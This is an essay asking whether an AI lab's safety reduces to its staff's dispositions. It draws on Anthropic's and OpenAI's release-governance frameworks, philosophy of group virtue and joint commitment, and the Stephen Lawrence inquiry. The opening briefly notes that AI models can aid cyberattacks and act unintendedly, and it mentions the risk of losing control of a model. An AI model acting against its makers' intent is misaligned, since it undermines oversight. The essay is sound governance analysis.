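# Can the safety of an AI lab be reduced to the dispositions of its members?

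## What the question asks

A frontier AI lab, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of what anyone can build. These models can help people carry out cyberattacks or design weapons, and they sometimes act in ways their makers did not intend, so governments, customers and job applicants have reason to ask how safe a given lab is. Some of them look at the lab's people, asking whether the chief executive is sincere about risk and whether the researchers are careful. Others look at the organisation's norms, its rules for reaching decisions, and the reviews a model has to pass before release.

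The question of whether studying an organisation adds anything to studying its people is much older than AI. Philosophers have long argued over whether groups have virtues and vices of their own. On the simplest individualist view, summativism, a group has a trait if and only if enough of its members have it. Critics reply that a company of careful people might still act carelessly, and that a company might hold ordinary people to a high standard.

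### Who decides on a release

Many people take part in the decision to release a new model. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, in-house experts assess the dangers and draft a Risk Report. Colleagues then look for weak methods and gaps in the reasoning, and trusted outsiders usually comment too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or deploy based on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The one exception is that the board and the Trust must approve the report themselves if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic's models add little to the risk other companies' models already pose.

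Risk Reports come out every three to six months rather than with each model, so a particular release depends heavily on the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties include approving deployment decisions. Employees who believe the company is violating the policy can report it anonymously. At least one of the executives who can receive these reports does not answer to the Officer, and complaints about the Officer also go to a board member. But these reports are only for violations of the policy, so a tester who concludes that the company followed the procedure but the model is dangerous has to argue against the release at the feedback stage or in public.

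OpenAI divides the work differently. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, whose present form dates from April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends safeguards, top management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend approval, further evaluation or stronger protections. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. By November it had begun to embed outside assessors, whom it lists in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

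Both companies have faced hard release decisions this year. In September, OpenAI judged Astra to be its first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which calls for stronger safeguards, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. At the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

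### Disposition, virtue and organisational safety

A disposition is a stable tendency to notice, judge or act in a certain way in the relevant circumstances, such as a tester's tendency to recheck surprising results. A disposition may never show itself if those circumstances never arise. For example, someone who would speak up if asked has that disposition even if nobody asks.

A virtue is a disposition that is good to have and that reflects well on whoever has it, such as honesty or courage. Philosophers usually think a virtue requires more than the right behaviour. An honest person tells the truth partly because they care about the truth, so someone who tells it only for fear of being caught lying is not honest in this sense. This requirement is one reason to doubt that a company could have virtues.

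Organisational safety is an organisation's reliable tendency to prevent, detect and correct serious harm from its own work. A lab could have this tendency without deserving moral praise. A clean record doesn't establish that a lab has it, since ten harmless releases may be partly due to luck. The definition leaves open whether the tendency is nothing more than the dispositions of the staff or depends on what people in hazardous industries call a safety culture, the shared assumptions and practices that determine how much weight safety gets.

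### The reductive argument

The case for looking only at the people runs in four steps:

1. A lab acts only through its members.
2. What members do flows from their dispositions.
3. So the members' dispositions fix how safe the lab is.
4. So assessing the people is enough.

Both sides accept step 1. The economist Ludwig von Mises, a firm individualist, wrote that the hangman, not the state, executes a criminal. Geoffrey Hodgson, an economist who criticises individualism, cites that line in *Meanings of Methodological Individualism* (2007), and he too accepts that if all individuals disappeared, every social structure would disappear with them. In *Methodological individualism today* (2012), the philosopher Daniel Little argues that claims about what social things are made of are the only part of the individualist programme that still seems clearly plausible. Nobody in the dispute thinks a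 lab can release a model except through the people who test it, approve it and put it online.

The first problem is in step 2, because what people do depends not only on their dispositions but also on what they know, what authority they have and what others expect of them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the danger of losing control of a model depends in part on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Willingness is a disposition, but a requirement is a circumstance, and it can make even an unwilling developer hold the model back. Step 2 is therefore false if it means that dispositions alone produce conduct. If it means that dispositions and circumstances together produce conduct, it is true, but step 3 does not follow, because circumstances may also help determine how safe the lab is.

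The individualist has a good answer to this, which is that people have to create and enforce a lab's requirements. Somebody had to want an anonymous reporting channel before it existed, and the channel protects nobody if the people who receive the reports ignore them. On this view, the circumstances a member faces inside a lab are mostly the work of other members, past and present, and so depend on those members' dispositions. How much this answer establishes depends on what the individualist means by saying that a lab's safety "comes down to" its people.

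### Three senses of "reducible"

Calling a group property reducible can mean that facts about individual members are enough to constitute it, to explain it, or to assess it. These are separate claims, and the reductive argument starts from the claim about constitution and ends with the claim about assessment. *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the dispute over explanation as one of several between individualists and holists.

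*Constitution* concerns whether a lab, leaving aside its buildings and computers, consists of anything besides individuals and their relations. Most people on both sides think it doesn't. Their view still allows a group to have properties that none of its members has alone. Hodgson compares this to water, whose properties differ from those of hydrogen and oxygen.

*Explanation* concerns what best accounts for an outcome. The individualist position here is methodological individualism. Joseph Schumpeter coined the term in 1908, but Max Weber worked out the doctrine, which holds that social scientists should explain social phenomena as the results of individual actions, and explain those actions by what the individuals believed and wanted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism* explains that this doctrine is milder than atomism. An atomist tries to describe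 people as they would be before any contact with one another (Hobbes imagined men springing out of the earth like mushrooms) and to derive society from that. Weber could allow that people's beliefs and wants are thoroughly social.

Methodological individualism is attractive mainly because it guards against the common mistake of inferring from a group's interest in something that each member has a reason to bring it about. Mancur Olson showed in 1965 that this inference fails because each member may do better still by leaving the work to the rest. Everyone at a lab might benefit from thorough testing while each team hopes that another team will accept the delay. Asking what each team had reason to do reveals this problem, which an observer would miss by thinking only of the lab's interest in safety.

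J. W. N. Watkins, who defended the doctrine in the 1950s, distinguished "rock-bottom" explanations, which reach the individuals, from "half-way" ones, which stop short. A half-way explanation can still be true and useful. Criminologists might establish, without knowing what any offender was thinking, that violent crime fell in the United States in the 1990s because there were fewer young men.

List and Spiekermann (2013), in *Methodological Individualism and Holism in Political Science*, go further and state when a group-level explanation is better than an individual-level one. It must be possible to describe the system at more than one level. Many different configurations of individuals must be able to produce the group-level property, so many that no one could restate it in individual terms. And the causal relation must hold whichever configuration is in place. Their example is the hypothesis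 that democracies do not go to war with one another, since very different sets of citizens and officials can make up a democracy. A lab could meet the same conditions, though it would take evidence to show that any actual lab does. Suppose that labs where a reviewer can stop a release catch more dangerous models than labs where reviewers only advise, and that this stays true as staff come and go. The power to stop a release would then explain the difference better than facts about the individual reviewers.

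*Assessment* is the question of whether one can tell how good a lab is at preventing harm by judging its people. Assessment and explanation can each succeed without the other. If careful people prefer to work at labs with good procedures, the character of the staff will be a usable sign of a safe lab even where the procedures alone make it safe. Conversely, an investigator may trace a bad release to one manager's signature, although nobody who interviewed that manager beforehand would have predicted it.

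### The same people under a different rule

Philosophers often use the term supervenience for the modest claim about constitution. A lab's safety supervenes on its members if the safety cannot differ unless the individuals or their relations differ. The picture on a screen supervenes on the pixels in the same way, because the picture cannot change unless at least one pixel changes. A small example suggests that supervenience does little to settle the question, though it sounds like a victory for the individualist.

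Suppose two AI labs each have four people who review a model before launch, and the reviewers at one lab have the same dispositions as those at the other. At each lab, three reviewers have finished their tests and are satisfied. The fourth is slow and scrupulous, needs another week for her tests, and won't object or sign off without evidence. The first lab releases a model on launch day unless a reviewer objects in writing, so it releases this one on schedule. The second lab requires all four reviewers to sign off, so it waits, and if the remaining tests reveal a danger, it finds out before release.

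The example is consistent with supervenience, because the two labs differ in the relations among their members. The fourth reviewer's silence holds up her colleagues in one lab and not in the other. But her scruples are the same in both labs, so they cannot explain why only one lab released its model; the difference lies in the rule. An individualist can fairly say that somebody chose each rule and that everybody goes along with it. A full history of the two labs would include those facts, but they would not make the reviewers' characters the reason for the difference.

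Supervenience also doesn't show that a lab's safety can be assessed from its members' characters alone. Complete files on each reviewer's character would be the same at both labs, so an inspector who had only these files could not tell which lab was more likely to catch a dangerous model.

Companies do change their rules while keeping the same people. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report. That change can matter even if the trustees are no more vigilant than before.

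### Which facts count as facts about individuals

The inspector would have done better if the files had recorded which rule the reviewers worked under. Whether that rule is a fact about the reviewers depends on what counts as a fact about individuals, and Hodgson found that advocates of methodological individualism rarely specify this. Some seem to want explanations in terms of individuals alone, others in terms of individuals and the relations between them. Watkins allows a rock-bottom explanation to use the "dispositions, beliefs, resources and inter-relations of individuals", which is much more than step 2 of the reductive argument mentions.

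Hodgson argues that nobody has yet explained a social phenomenon in terms of individuals alone. Even economists' models of exchange assume a shared language, property rights and some means of enforcing them. Attempts to explain how such institutions arose always start from earlier institutions. He offers no formal proof and concedes that one counterexample would refute the claim, but he knew of none.

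A rough test of whether something belongs to the person rather than the post is whether they would take it to another employer. People would take their patience or a habit of rechecking surprising results with them, but Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer would leave behind the authority to approve deployments, because it comes with the post. Hodgson makes the general point that people bring their own powers to a position and acquire others from the relations that go with it. Some traits are harder to place. A reviewer may be suspicious at work and trusting at home because the job calls for suspicion, and may or may not remain suspicious in the next job.

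If roles, reporting lines and rules all count as facts about individuals, the reductive argument is hard to refute but loses most of its interest. "Assessing the people" would then include checking who can stop a release and whether anyone acts on anonymous reports, which is what the critics wanted to examine. Hodgson remarks that one could just as well call this version "methodological institutionalism".

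If only portable traits count, the argument keeps its conclusion that we could tell how safe a lab is from a good enough file on everyone's character. But then the two review rules are a counterexample even to supervenience, because the labs differ while every portable trait stays the same. A defender has to reply that such cases are rare or minor, perhaps because people of good character nearly always adopt good rules and follow them. This empirical claim might be right.

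The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). The dispute is about how the company organises its staff. If only members' portable traits counted, outsiders would, oddly, have to treat the dispute as irrelevant to OpenAI's safety unless the people had changed too.

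## Group traits as sums of members' traits

If summativism is right, one could find out whether a lab is careful by counting its careful members. Philosophers have examined this idea mainly for virtues and vices such as fair-mindedness, and mainly in small groups such as juries and committees. Their counterexamples extend fairly easily to larger organisations, though some are weaker than they first seem.

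### Simple summativism

Lahroodi (2007), in *Collective Epistemic Virtues*, defines simple summativism as the view that a group has a trait if and only if all or most of its members have it. Broncano-Berrocal, in *Pluralistic Summativism about Group Belief*, traces the label to the philosopher Anthony Quinton. In 1975 Quinton contrasted "The French middle class is thrifty", which is true if most people in that class are thrifty, with "The British aristocracy is hierarchically arranged", which is not true of any individual aristocrat. He thought statements about a group's beliefs and other states of mind were always of the first kind, an indirect way of talking about the members.

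Much of the view's appeal is that it doesn't require groups to have minds. People have virtues partly because they have minds, and Baddorf and McKay (2024) point out in *A Theory of Collective Virtue* that it can sound absurd to credit an organisation with a mind over and above those of its members. If "the Eighty-Second Airborne was brave" means only that most soldiers in that American army division were brave, it can be true without the division having a mind of its own.

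The words "if and only if" mean, for example, that having mostly careful members is both necessary and sufficient for a group to be careful. The critics' careless company of careful people would show that it is not sufficient, and their company that holds ordinary people to a high standard would show that it is not necessary. Lahroodi's verdict that individualist accounts of group virtue are "either too weak or too strong" fits these two objections, since a condition is too weak if groups without the virtue can meet it and too strong if groups with the virtue can fail to meet it.

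Few critics deny that some group traits are sums of members' traits. De Rooij (2022) allows in *Group Character* that someone who praises a fire brigade for its bravery may well mean to praise the individual firefighters. The dispute is over whether every group trait works this way.

### Three ways to describe a group

In *Can There Be Institutional Virtues?*, Fricker (2010) uses the term "institutionalised groups" for groups governed at least loosely by norms or procedures, such as juries and committees. One can describe such a group as a number of individuals, as a collective, or as a formal structure. A juror who says that the jury was fair-minded may mean that enough of the jurors were, or that the jury as a body was. If she adds that the jury is a just system, she is talking about the procedure, regardless of who serves.

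Criticism is ambiguous in the same way. People who call a child protection service negligent may mean that a social worker neglected a family, that a team failed to share information, or that the service has no mechanism for passing on cases when someone falls ill or leaves. Replacing the social worker would not fix the missing mechanism. Fricker does not think the missing mechanism is literally a vice, because a procedure by itself has no will and cannot deserve blame. This hardly matters for organisational safety, because a case that nobody passes on leaves a child unprotected whether or not the fault counts as a vice.

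A simple summativist describes every group as a number of individuals. Fricker accepts that description for buyers of Swedish cars, who are a safety-conscious group only because each buyer is safety-conscious. She argues that it fails elsewhere, using cases where members face social pressure, adopt attitudes as part of a role, or have traits that cancel each other out.

### Acting out of character

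Lahroodi imagines a church committee whose members are each open-minded about gay rights but become closed-minded about them when they meet as a committee. Perhaps they want to appear to follow the church's position, or they expect powerful people outside the committee to react badly. Fricker gives the example of a football team of uncompetitive people who come to care passionately about winning when they play together.

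The church committee counts against both halves of simple summativism. Every member is open-minded but the committee is not, so the members' having a trait is not sufficient for the group to have it. Nor is it necessary, because the committee is closed-minded although no member is.

Fricker nevertheless thinks a summativist can answer that each member displays closed-mindedness during the meeting, even if this is out of character, and that the committee's closed-mindedness is the sum of these displays. The same answer covers a case in *The Criteria for the Emergence of Collective Epistemic Traits* (Đorđević and Berber 2025). Ten scientists find mistakes in their published work that nobody else has noticed. Three of them, who are intellectually courageous in everything they do, insist on correcting the record and offer to take the blame. The other seven would rather carry on, but they eventually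 follow the three's example, and all ten admit the mistakes. The team has acted courageously although only three members are courageous people. A summativist can say that all ten were courageous during this episode.

This works better for the football team than for the church committee. The players come to care about winning, so each of them has some competitiveness to add to the team's. Committee members who keep quiet only because they fear the authorities may be as open-minded as ever, so the summativist would have to derive the committee's closed-mindedness from the silence of its ten members. That may be a fair description of how the committee's trait arises, but it doesn't fit the view that a group has a trait because its members have the same one.

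The answer also changes what summativism claims. *Collective Virtue* (Byerly and Byerly 2016) states the simple view in terms of members "considered independently from their membership", and the church committee is a counterexample to that version. Summativists can avoid the counterexample only by counting how members behave inside the group. This is a large concession for assessing a lab, because an assessor who interviewed the staff privately would find ten open-minded people, and would have to sit in on the meetings to learn that none of them speaks up.

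### Attitudes that come with a role

Fricker thinks a different kind of case is more decisive. It depends on what the philosopher Christine Korsgaard calls practical identities, the capacities in which a person may face a choice, such as parent, professional or friend. Fricker's example is the committee of an amateur dramatics society that takes over the town hall every Thursday evening and fills all the parking spaces. As local residents, the committee members would not be sorry if the society closed, but they work wholeheartedly for its survival because their position on the committee commits them to it.

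The dramatics committee cares deeply about something to which all its members are privately indifferent, so a group can care without its members privately caring. Its members depart from their private attitudes for a different reason than the church committee's members do. Fear silences the church members, who might have been bolder. The dramatics committee members know which of their conflicting attitudes their position obliges them to act on, and colleagues could fairly complain if they acted on the other one.

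A summativist may want to repeat the earlier answer and add up the commitments that people have as committee members. Fricker replies that individuals considered independently of the group do not have these commitments. The summativist can still add them up, since every member has the commitment while serving, but must give up hope of explaining the group's trait by traits that people had before they joined and would take with them when they left. Fricker builds her own account of group virtue on cases of this kind, using Margaret Gilbert's idea of joint commitment.

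Lahroodi gives a second example, which Fricker places under the same heading. Two committees have the same members but different remits, and as a result they have different traits. Suppose the same five engineers sit on one committee that looks for reasons to delay a product and on another that looks for ways to speed it up, and only the first committee is cautious. If most of the engineers are cautious, then a cautious majority is not sufficient to make a committee cautious, because the second committee has one and is not cautious. If most of them are not cautious, then a cautious majority is not necessary, because the first committee is cautious without one. Either way, simple summativism is wrong about one of the committees.

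### Prejudices that cancel out

In Fricker's remaining case, every member of a debating society is thoroughly prejudiced, but the prejudices oppose one another and are equally strong. They cancel out in debate, through what she calls an invisible hand, so the society as a whole is neutral. She compares the society to a courtroom, where prosecution and defence each argue for one side only.

The case refutes the claim of necessity because the group is neutral without a single neutral member. It also shows that prejudice in every member is not sufficient to make a group prejudiced. The summativist cannot reply that the members are acting out of character, since they are as prejudiced in the debate as outside it.

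This case is a much weaker objection to individualists who are not summativists. Anyone who knows what each member thinks, and how strongly, can work out that the debate will balance. Fricker agrees that facts about individuals are explanatorily basic here. The group's neutrality reduces to those facts in the sense that they explain it, though it can't be derived by counting neutral members.

Fricker denies that the society has a virtue. Suppose that a jury reaches a fair verdict only because its members' prejudices happen to cancel out. No good motive or skill produced the verdict, because the jurors are not sensitive to the demands of fairness, either individually or together. The verdict is fair by accident, so the jury deserves no credit for it and has at most a "shadow" version of fair-mindedness. Fricker adds that this conclusion matters little, because the example of the dramatics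 committee is enough to refute summativism whether or not readers agree with her about the society.

For organisational safety, the more practical problem with accidental balance is that it may not last. Imagine a lab where two executives are too eager to release models and two others are too reluctant, by the same amount. Their decisions may be well balanced for years. But if one of the reluctant executives retires, the lab becomes reckless even though none of the remaining members has changed, so it was never reliably safe. If the lab instead had a settled practice of appointing people to argue each side, as courts do, and replacing them when they left, the balance would no longer depend on luck, even though the individuals might be just as one-sided as before.

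Members' traits can also combine well without cancelling out. Đorđević and Berber describe two students, one excessively meticulous and the other superficial, who write a paper together. The superficial student keeps producing new ideas, which leaves her partner no time for irrelevant detail, while the meticulous one keeps insisting that they work the ideas out properly. Together they are studious, which Đorđević and Berber regard as a trait that emerges from the interaction and is not a sum of the students' traits. But by their account the partnership changes both students while it lasts, so a summativist could reply, as Fricker allows for the football team, that each is uncharacteristically studious in the other's company. The debaters are a harder case for the summativist because they never change.

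### Weighted members

A summativist need not count every member's opinion equally. Broncano-Berrocal, who defends summativism about group belief, gives the example of a group of ten in which an expert's opinion counts for five points and anyone else's for one. If two experts believe a proposition and the other eight members reject it, the group believes it by ten points to eight, even though most members don't. Broncano-Berrocal concludes that a group's belief depends on whether it is held by enough members whose opinions carry sufficient weight. On this account, summativists may appeal to procedures and to relations between members, as long as they hold that a group never believes something that none of its members believes.

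Applied to traits, this version allows a lab to count as careful even if its junior staff are not, as long as its few senior reviewers are careful and their judgement is what counts. It still cannot explain the debating society, which has a trait that none of its members has. Broncano-Berrocal warns against deciding between theories by intuitions about such cases alone, and somebody could deny that the society is neutral. But that denial would not help anyone assess an organisation, because assessing it includes finding out whether its outcomes are fair.

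In the example of the ten, a rule fixes the weights. In a subtler kind of sum, the weights come from how much each member trusts the others. Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner developed this model of consensus in the 1970s, and Konzelmann Ziv (2012) uses it in *Institutional virtue* to explain how an institution could have a virtue.

### The Lehrer-Wagner model

Each member begins with an estimate of some quantity and divides a total weight of 1 among all the members, including themselves, according to how much they respect each member's judgement. Everyone then replaces their estimate with the weighted average of all the estimates, and the group repeats this until the estimates stop changing.

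Suppose that two reviewers at a lab, A and B, estimate the probability that a model will cause serious harm. A says 0.1 and B says 0.4. A gives weight 0.8 to A's own judgement and 0.2 to B's. B gives 0.4 to A's judgement and keeps 0.6. After one round A's estimate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16, and B's is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.28. With the same weights in every round, they continue like this:

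| Round | A's estimate | B's estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.160 | 0.280 | 0.120 |
| 2 | 0.184 | 0.232 | 0.048 |
| 3 | 0.194 | 0.213 | 0.019 |
| Limit | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0 |

The gap shrinks to 40 per cent of its size in each round, so the two estimates approach a common value. That value is a weighted average of their estimates, with weights *p* for A and 1 − *p* for B chosen so that the average stays the same from one round to the next. This requires *p* = 0.8*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 2/3, so the consensus is 2/3 × 0.1 + 1/3 × 0.4 = 0.2.

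A plain average would have been 0.25. The result is lower, closer to A's estimate, because A gives a weight of 0.8 to A's own judgement, while B gives only 0.6 to B's own. If B kept 0.8 and A gave B 0.4, the same starting estimates would lead to 0.3. A lab that holds back any model with an estimated risk above 0.25 would release the model in the first case but not in the second.

### From consensus to virtue

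Konzelmann Ziv takes an institution to exist to carry out certain duties. If reliably carrying them out were enough for virtue, every functioning institution would be virtuous, and calling one virtuous would add nothing. So she looks for virtue in what institutions do beyond their duty. Her example is the fire brigade that faced radioactive contamination at Fukushima. The brigade could not have acted bravely unless individual firefighters had been willing to do more than their duty, and she doubts that a brigade of cowards could get this willingness from their role.

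A brigade's bravery must therefore be continuous with its members' traits, but Konzelmann Ziv does not think it is just the number of brave members. Over years of working together, firefighters act more or less bravely and learn how far they can rely on one another. She proposes that their individual performances, weighted by this mutual trust, converge on a trait of the brigade, as the estimates do in the model. Following Lehrer, she calls the result an "amalgam" of individual contributions rather than a sum.

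This model keeps much of individualism. Every starting estimate belongs to a person, and so does every weight, because it records how much one person respects another. Once consensus is complete, even simple summativism is true of the final estimate, which the group and each of its members share. But the model adds a structure of mutual trust. Neither A nor B began at 0.2, and nobody could calculate that figure from their two estimates without knowing the weights. If B moves to another lab, B's patience moves too, but A's respect for B has no effect there, and B's new colleagues will have to form their own opinion.

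Such a structure may not serve safety well. Martini, Sprenger and Colyvan (2012), in *Resolving Disagreement Through Mutual Respect*, doubt that repeated averaging is a rational way to settle questions of fact. After the first round, the reviewers have already taken each other's views into account, and they learn nothing new about the AI model when a colleague shifts. Repetition also favours stubborn reviewers. If A gave B no weight while B kept giving A a weight of 0.4, the consensus would be A's original estimate of 0.1. Martini and colleagues also ask why people should use ordinary averages when others are available. A weighted geometric average, which multiplies the estimates instead of adding them, would bring the two reviewers to about 0.16 with their original weights.

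A more worrying objection for a lab is that weights based on reputation could make the group's estimate worse. Martini and colleagues cite research on expert judgement in which people regarded as experts usually did not perform better. They argue that the model works better when people disagree about values, because the weights can then express how much people care about one another's preferences and there is no fact for the group to get wrong. A release decision involves both facts and values. The reviewers may reasonably defer to each other about how much risk is acceptable, but the probability of harm does not depend on whom they respect.

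Lehrer holds that people who give no weight to their colleagues' opinions are dogmatic. Goodin (2001), in *Consensus Interruptus*, disputes Lehrer's proof that patient people of goodwill must eventually agree. He warns that people could use this conclusion to excuse intolerance, because anyone who doesn't join the consensus then looks unreasonable. A lab that accepted Lehrer's conclusion would be quick to dismiss the one reviewer who still wanted another week of tests.

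Konzelmann Ziv's use of the model has a further limit, because a weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest of the numbers averaged. If all the members of Lahroodi's church committee bring their private open-mindedness to the meeting, no pattern of trust among them can produce a closed-minded committee. The model gives that result only if the inputs are the traits members display under pressure, and then the pressure, rather than the averaging, explains the result. Konzelmann Ziv may accept this, since she insists on continuity between members and institution, but it means the model cannot explain how people who are careful on their own become careless together.

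## Joint commitment and traits people have only in a role

The members of the amateur dramatics committee are privately indifferent to their society, so averaging their attitudes can't produce a committee that cares about it. In *Can There Be Institutional Virtues?*, Fricker uses an idea from Margaret Gilbert to explain how the committee can still care. Gilbert has argued since the 1980s that people can commit themselves as a group, and that such a commitment is more than a set of personal ones.

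### How a joint commitment works

In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, Gilbert (2022) describes José and Marta walking to the bank together. If José stops halfway, Marta is in a position to demand an explanation and rebuke him, but a passing stranger is not. José also needs Marta's agreement to end the walk properly, and can't just announce that he is going home, unless they understood from the start that either could leave at any time.

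Gilbert explains this by saying that José and Marta have made a joint commitment. In the basic case, people make one when each openly expresses readiness to be committed together with the others, and all of them know that everyone has done so. They commit to doing something "as a body", which means acting together, as far as they can, as a single person with that goal would. The joint commitment gives each of them an individual commitment to do their share, which lasts only as long as the joint commitment does, and none of them can cancel the joint commitment alone.

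The parties need not personally want what they have committed to. *Shared intention and personal intentions* (Gilbert 2009) gives the example of Ned and Olive, who plan to hike to the top of a hill. During the climb, each privately decides to go only part of the way and puts off telling the other. When someone asks how far they intend to go, Olive says they intend to reach the top. Gilbert thinks this is true, because the plan stands until they give it up together. The goal need not be good either. Two burglars can owe it to each other to turn up for a burglary, although morally neither should go.

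The best-known rival account, by the philosopher Michael Bratman, does not use joint commitments. In its early form, two people share an intention when each intends that they do the thing together, each intends that they do it through both their intentions and through plans that fit together, and all of this is common knowledge. The account suits an individualist because it uses only personal intentions that refer to one another. Gilbert objects that people can drop a personal intention simply by changing their minds. If José and Marta had only personal intentions to walk to the bank together, José could end the walk by changing his mind, and Marta would have no grounds for complaint.

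Bratman's counterexample is a pair of singers who value their duets but tell each other that either may stop at any time. They seem to share an intention without owing each other anything. Gilbert answers that the singers have made a side agreement to proceed as if they had no obligations. This makes her theory rather hard to refute, because she could say the same about any pair who seem to owe each other nothing. Fricker doesn't have to settle the matter, because she needs only the weaker claim, familiar to anyone who has let down a colleague, that members of teams and committees often hold one another to commitments that none of them could drop alone.

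Joint commitment also extends to companies. Gilbert allows for joint commitments among people who have never met, and for groups that commit in advance to whatever a particular member decides. A lab's staff could therefore become jointly committed to a testing standard by openly accepting a manager's authority to set it.

### From commitment to virtue

On Fricker's account, a group has a virtue if its members jointly commit to a good motive or a good end and the group reliably achieves that end. She offers both versions because philosophers disagree about whether virtue consists of motive or skill. She thinks it varies by virtue, with kindness depending mainly on the agent's attitude and vigilance mainly on performance.

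A research team illustrates the version based on motive. Its members commit to being diligent and thorough about a set of findings, and agree to repeat the experiments to be sure. If one of them moves on to other work instead, the rest want to know why. For Fricker, committing to a motive means committing to its good end because it is good. None of the scientists has to be thorough in private, since each acquires the motive as a member of the team. If the team keeps its commitment over time and in varied conditions, the team itself is thorough. Praise belongs to the team first, and to particular scientists only if they contributed more than others.

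To illustrate the version based on skill, Fricker describes four soldiers on night watch who each look in a different direction. They commit to staying alert in this way, perhaps only because they were trained to. If they reliably spot enemy movement, the watch is vigilant whatever their motives. Another watch spends the night playing cards and nodding off. Its members never committed to anything bad, but they failed to commit to vigilance, and that is enough to make a night watch negligent.

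Lahroodi had objected that joint commitment requires groups to be too self-aware. A person can be compassionate without knowing it, but people cannot make an open commitment without knowing it. Fricker replies that the soldiers must know they have committed to watching for the enemy, but they needn't think of this as a virtue or know how reliably they succeed.

Because this account requires reliability, a lab whose staff sincerely pledge to test thoroughly but keep missing dangerous behaviour would not count as thorough. A team could also protect people well without any admirable motive, as the night watch example shows.

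### Passengers and stowaways

Fricker allows people to join a joint commitment without personally sharing its motive, so a group can be virtuous without being unanimous, even if every member has to take part in the commitment. In her example, some members of an appointments committee agree beforehand to promote equal opportunities. The others go along with this in roughly the right spirit, though they don't much care about the issue and wouldn't have noticed it if nobody had raised it. She calls these members passengers. They deserve some credit for the committee's fairness, but less than the members who led.

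Fricker even allows that a committee made up entirely of passengers could be virtuous. This could happen in an institution with effective procedures for equal opportunities, where people take on the commitment by joining the committee. The members might grumble about directives from above and still appoint people fairly.

Stowaways are members of a committee who do not even go along with its commitment, so strictly speaking only the other members have the virtue, not the committee as a whole. If the commitment is to something bad, a stowaway does not share the collective blame. An officer who refuses to join in a police station's racist jokes is a stowaway, and Fricker regards the refusal as an achievement because colleagues may shun anyone who won't take part. Members of a bad team keep each other in line with the same kind of rebukes that keep a good team thorough.

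The rule about stowaways seems too strict for a large organisation. A lab with a thousand employees will almost certainly have a few who don't go along with its commitment to safety, and that alone doesn't make the lab unsafe. Where they work matters far more, since a stowaway who designs the tests can do more damage than one who books travel. Passengers present a less obvious problem. Two committees may behave equally well this year, one because three members care and the rest follow them, the other because its procedures get everyone to comply. If those three members leave, the first committee may stop behaving well while the second continues.

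### Institutional racism in the London police

In April 1993 a group of white teenagers stabbed Stephen Lawrence, a Black eighteen-year-old, to death at a bus stop in London. The police investigation failed, and in 1999 a public inquiry led by Sir William Macpherson, a former judge, blamed professional incompetence, poor leadership and institutional racism. Macpherson defined institutional racism as an organisation's "collective failure" to serve people properly because of their ethnic origin, culture or colour. He said it could show in processes, attitudes and behaviour, including unwitting prejudice and thoughtlessness.

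Before the report came out, the head of the Metropolitan Police feared that the public would take the phrase to mean that most officers worked with racist intentions. The Home Secretary, Jack Straw, told the UK Parliament (1999) that the finding did not imply that all officers had such intentions. Fricker takes the confusion as a sign that the difference between a group's attitudes and its members' matters well beyond philosophy.

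Joint commitment explains part of what Macpherson described, namely what officers called "canteen culture", in which people trade racist nicknames and jokes and many go along who would never have started them. It explains less well how officers acted on the night of the murder. Duwayne Brooks, Lawrence's friend, had also been attacked, and Macpherson found that officers did not follow up his information energetically or appear to believe him. Nobody had openly expressed readiness to disbelieve a Black witness, and unwitting prejudice is close to the opposite of an open commitment.

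Fricker describes this failure as the absence of a virtue she calls testimonial justice. A team of investigators has this virtue if its members jointly commit to neutralising prejudice when they judge whom to believe. The officers at the scene, like the soldiers playing cards, lacked a commitment that their work required. This description is reasonable, but the case supports collectivism less strongly than the research team does, because an individualist can describe the same absence officer by officer. The research team's thoroughness, by contrast, at least seems to be something its members created together.

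Macpherson's criticism of "colour-blind" police routines, which ignored the differing needs of the communities the police served, concerns working practices more than anyone's commitment. Drawing on fieldwork in England and Wales, Souhami (2014), in *Institutional racism and police reform*, found that when police forces tried to act on his finding of institutional racism, managers concentrated on the language their staff used. Macpherson had wanted to draw attention away from individual behaviour and towards policies and practices, and none of his 70 recommendations covered the internal culture of the police. Souhami attributes the managers' response to the ambiguity of the term "institutional racism". Other critics she cites thought Macpherson's own definition put too much emphasis on individual attitudes.

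In 2023 a review by Louise Casey again found the Metropolitan Police institutionally racist, and misogynistic and homophobic as well (The Irish Times, *London Metropolitan police institutionally racist, misogynistic, homophobic, report finds*, 2023). Many of the officers of 1999 must have retired by then, so the problem probably did not lie only in a particular set of people, though the force could also have kept recruiting similar people or shaping new ones in the same way.

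### Procedures and institutional ethos

Fricker does not credit procedures themselves with virtues. She compares an institution's procedures to a skeleton that needs flesh from the people who carry them out. She considers clear rules for making complaints or declaring conflicts of interest vital because they encourage people to behave well. She thinks a well-designed institution will be virtuous as long as its people act virtuously, and she leaves open how far unusually good people could make up for a bad design.

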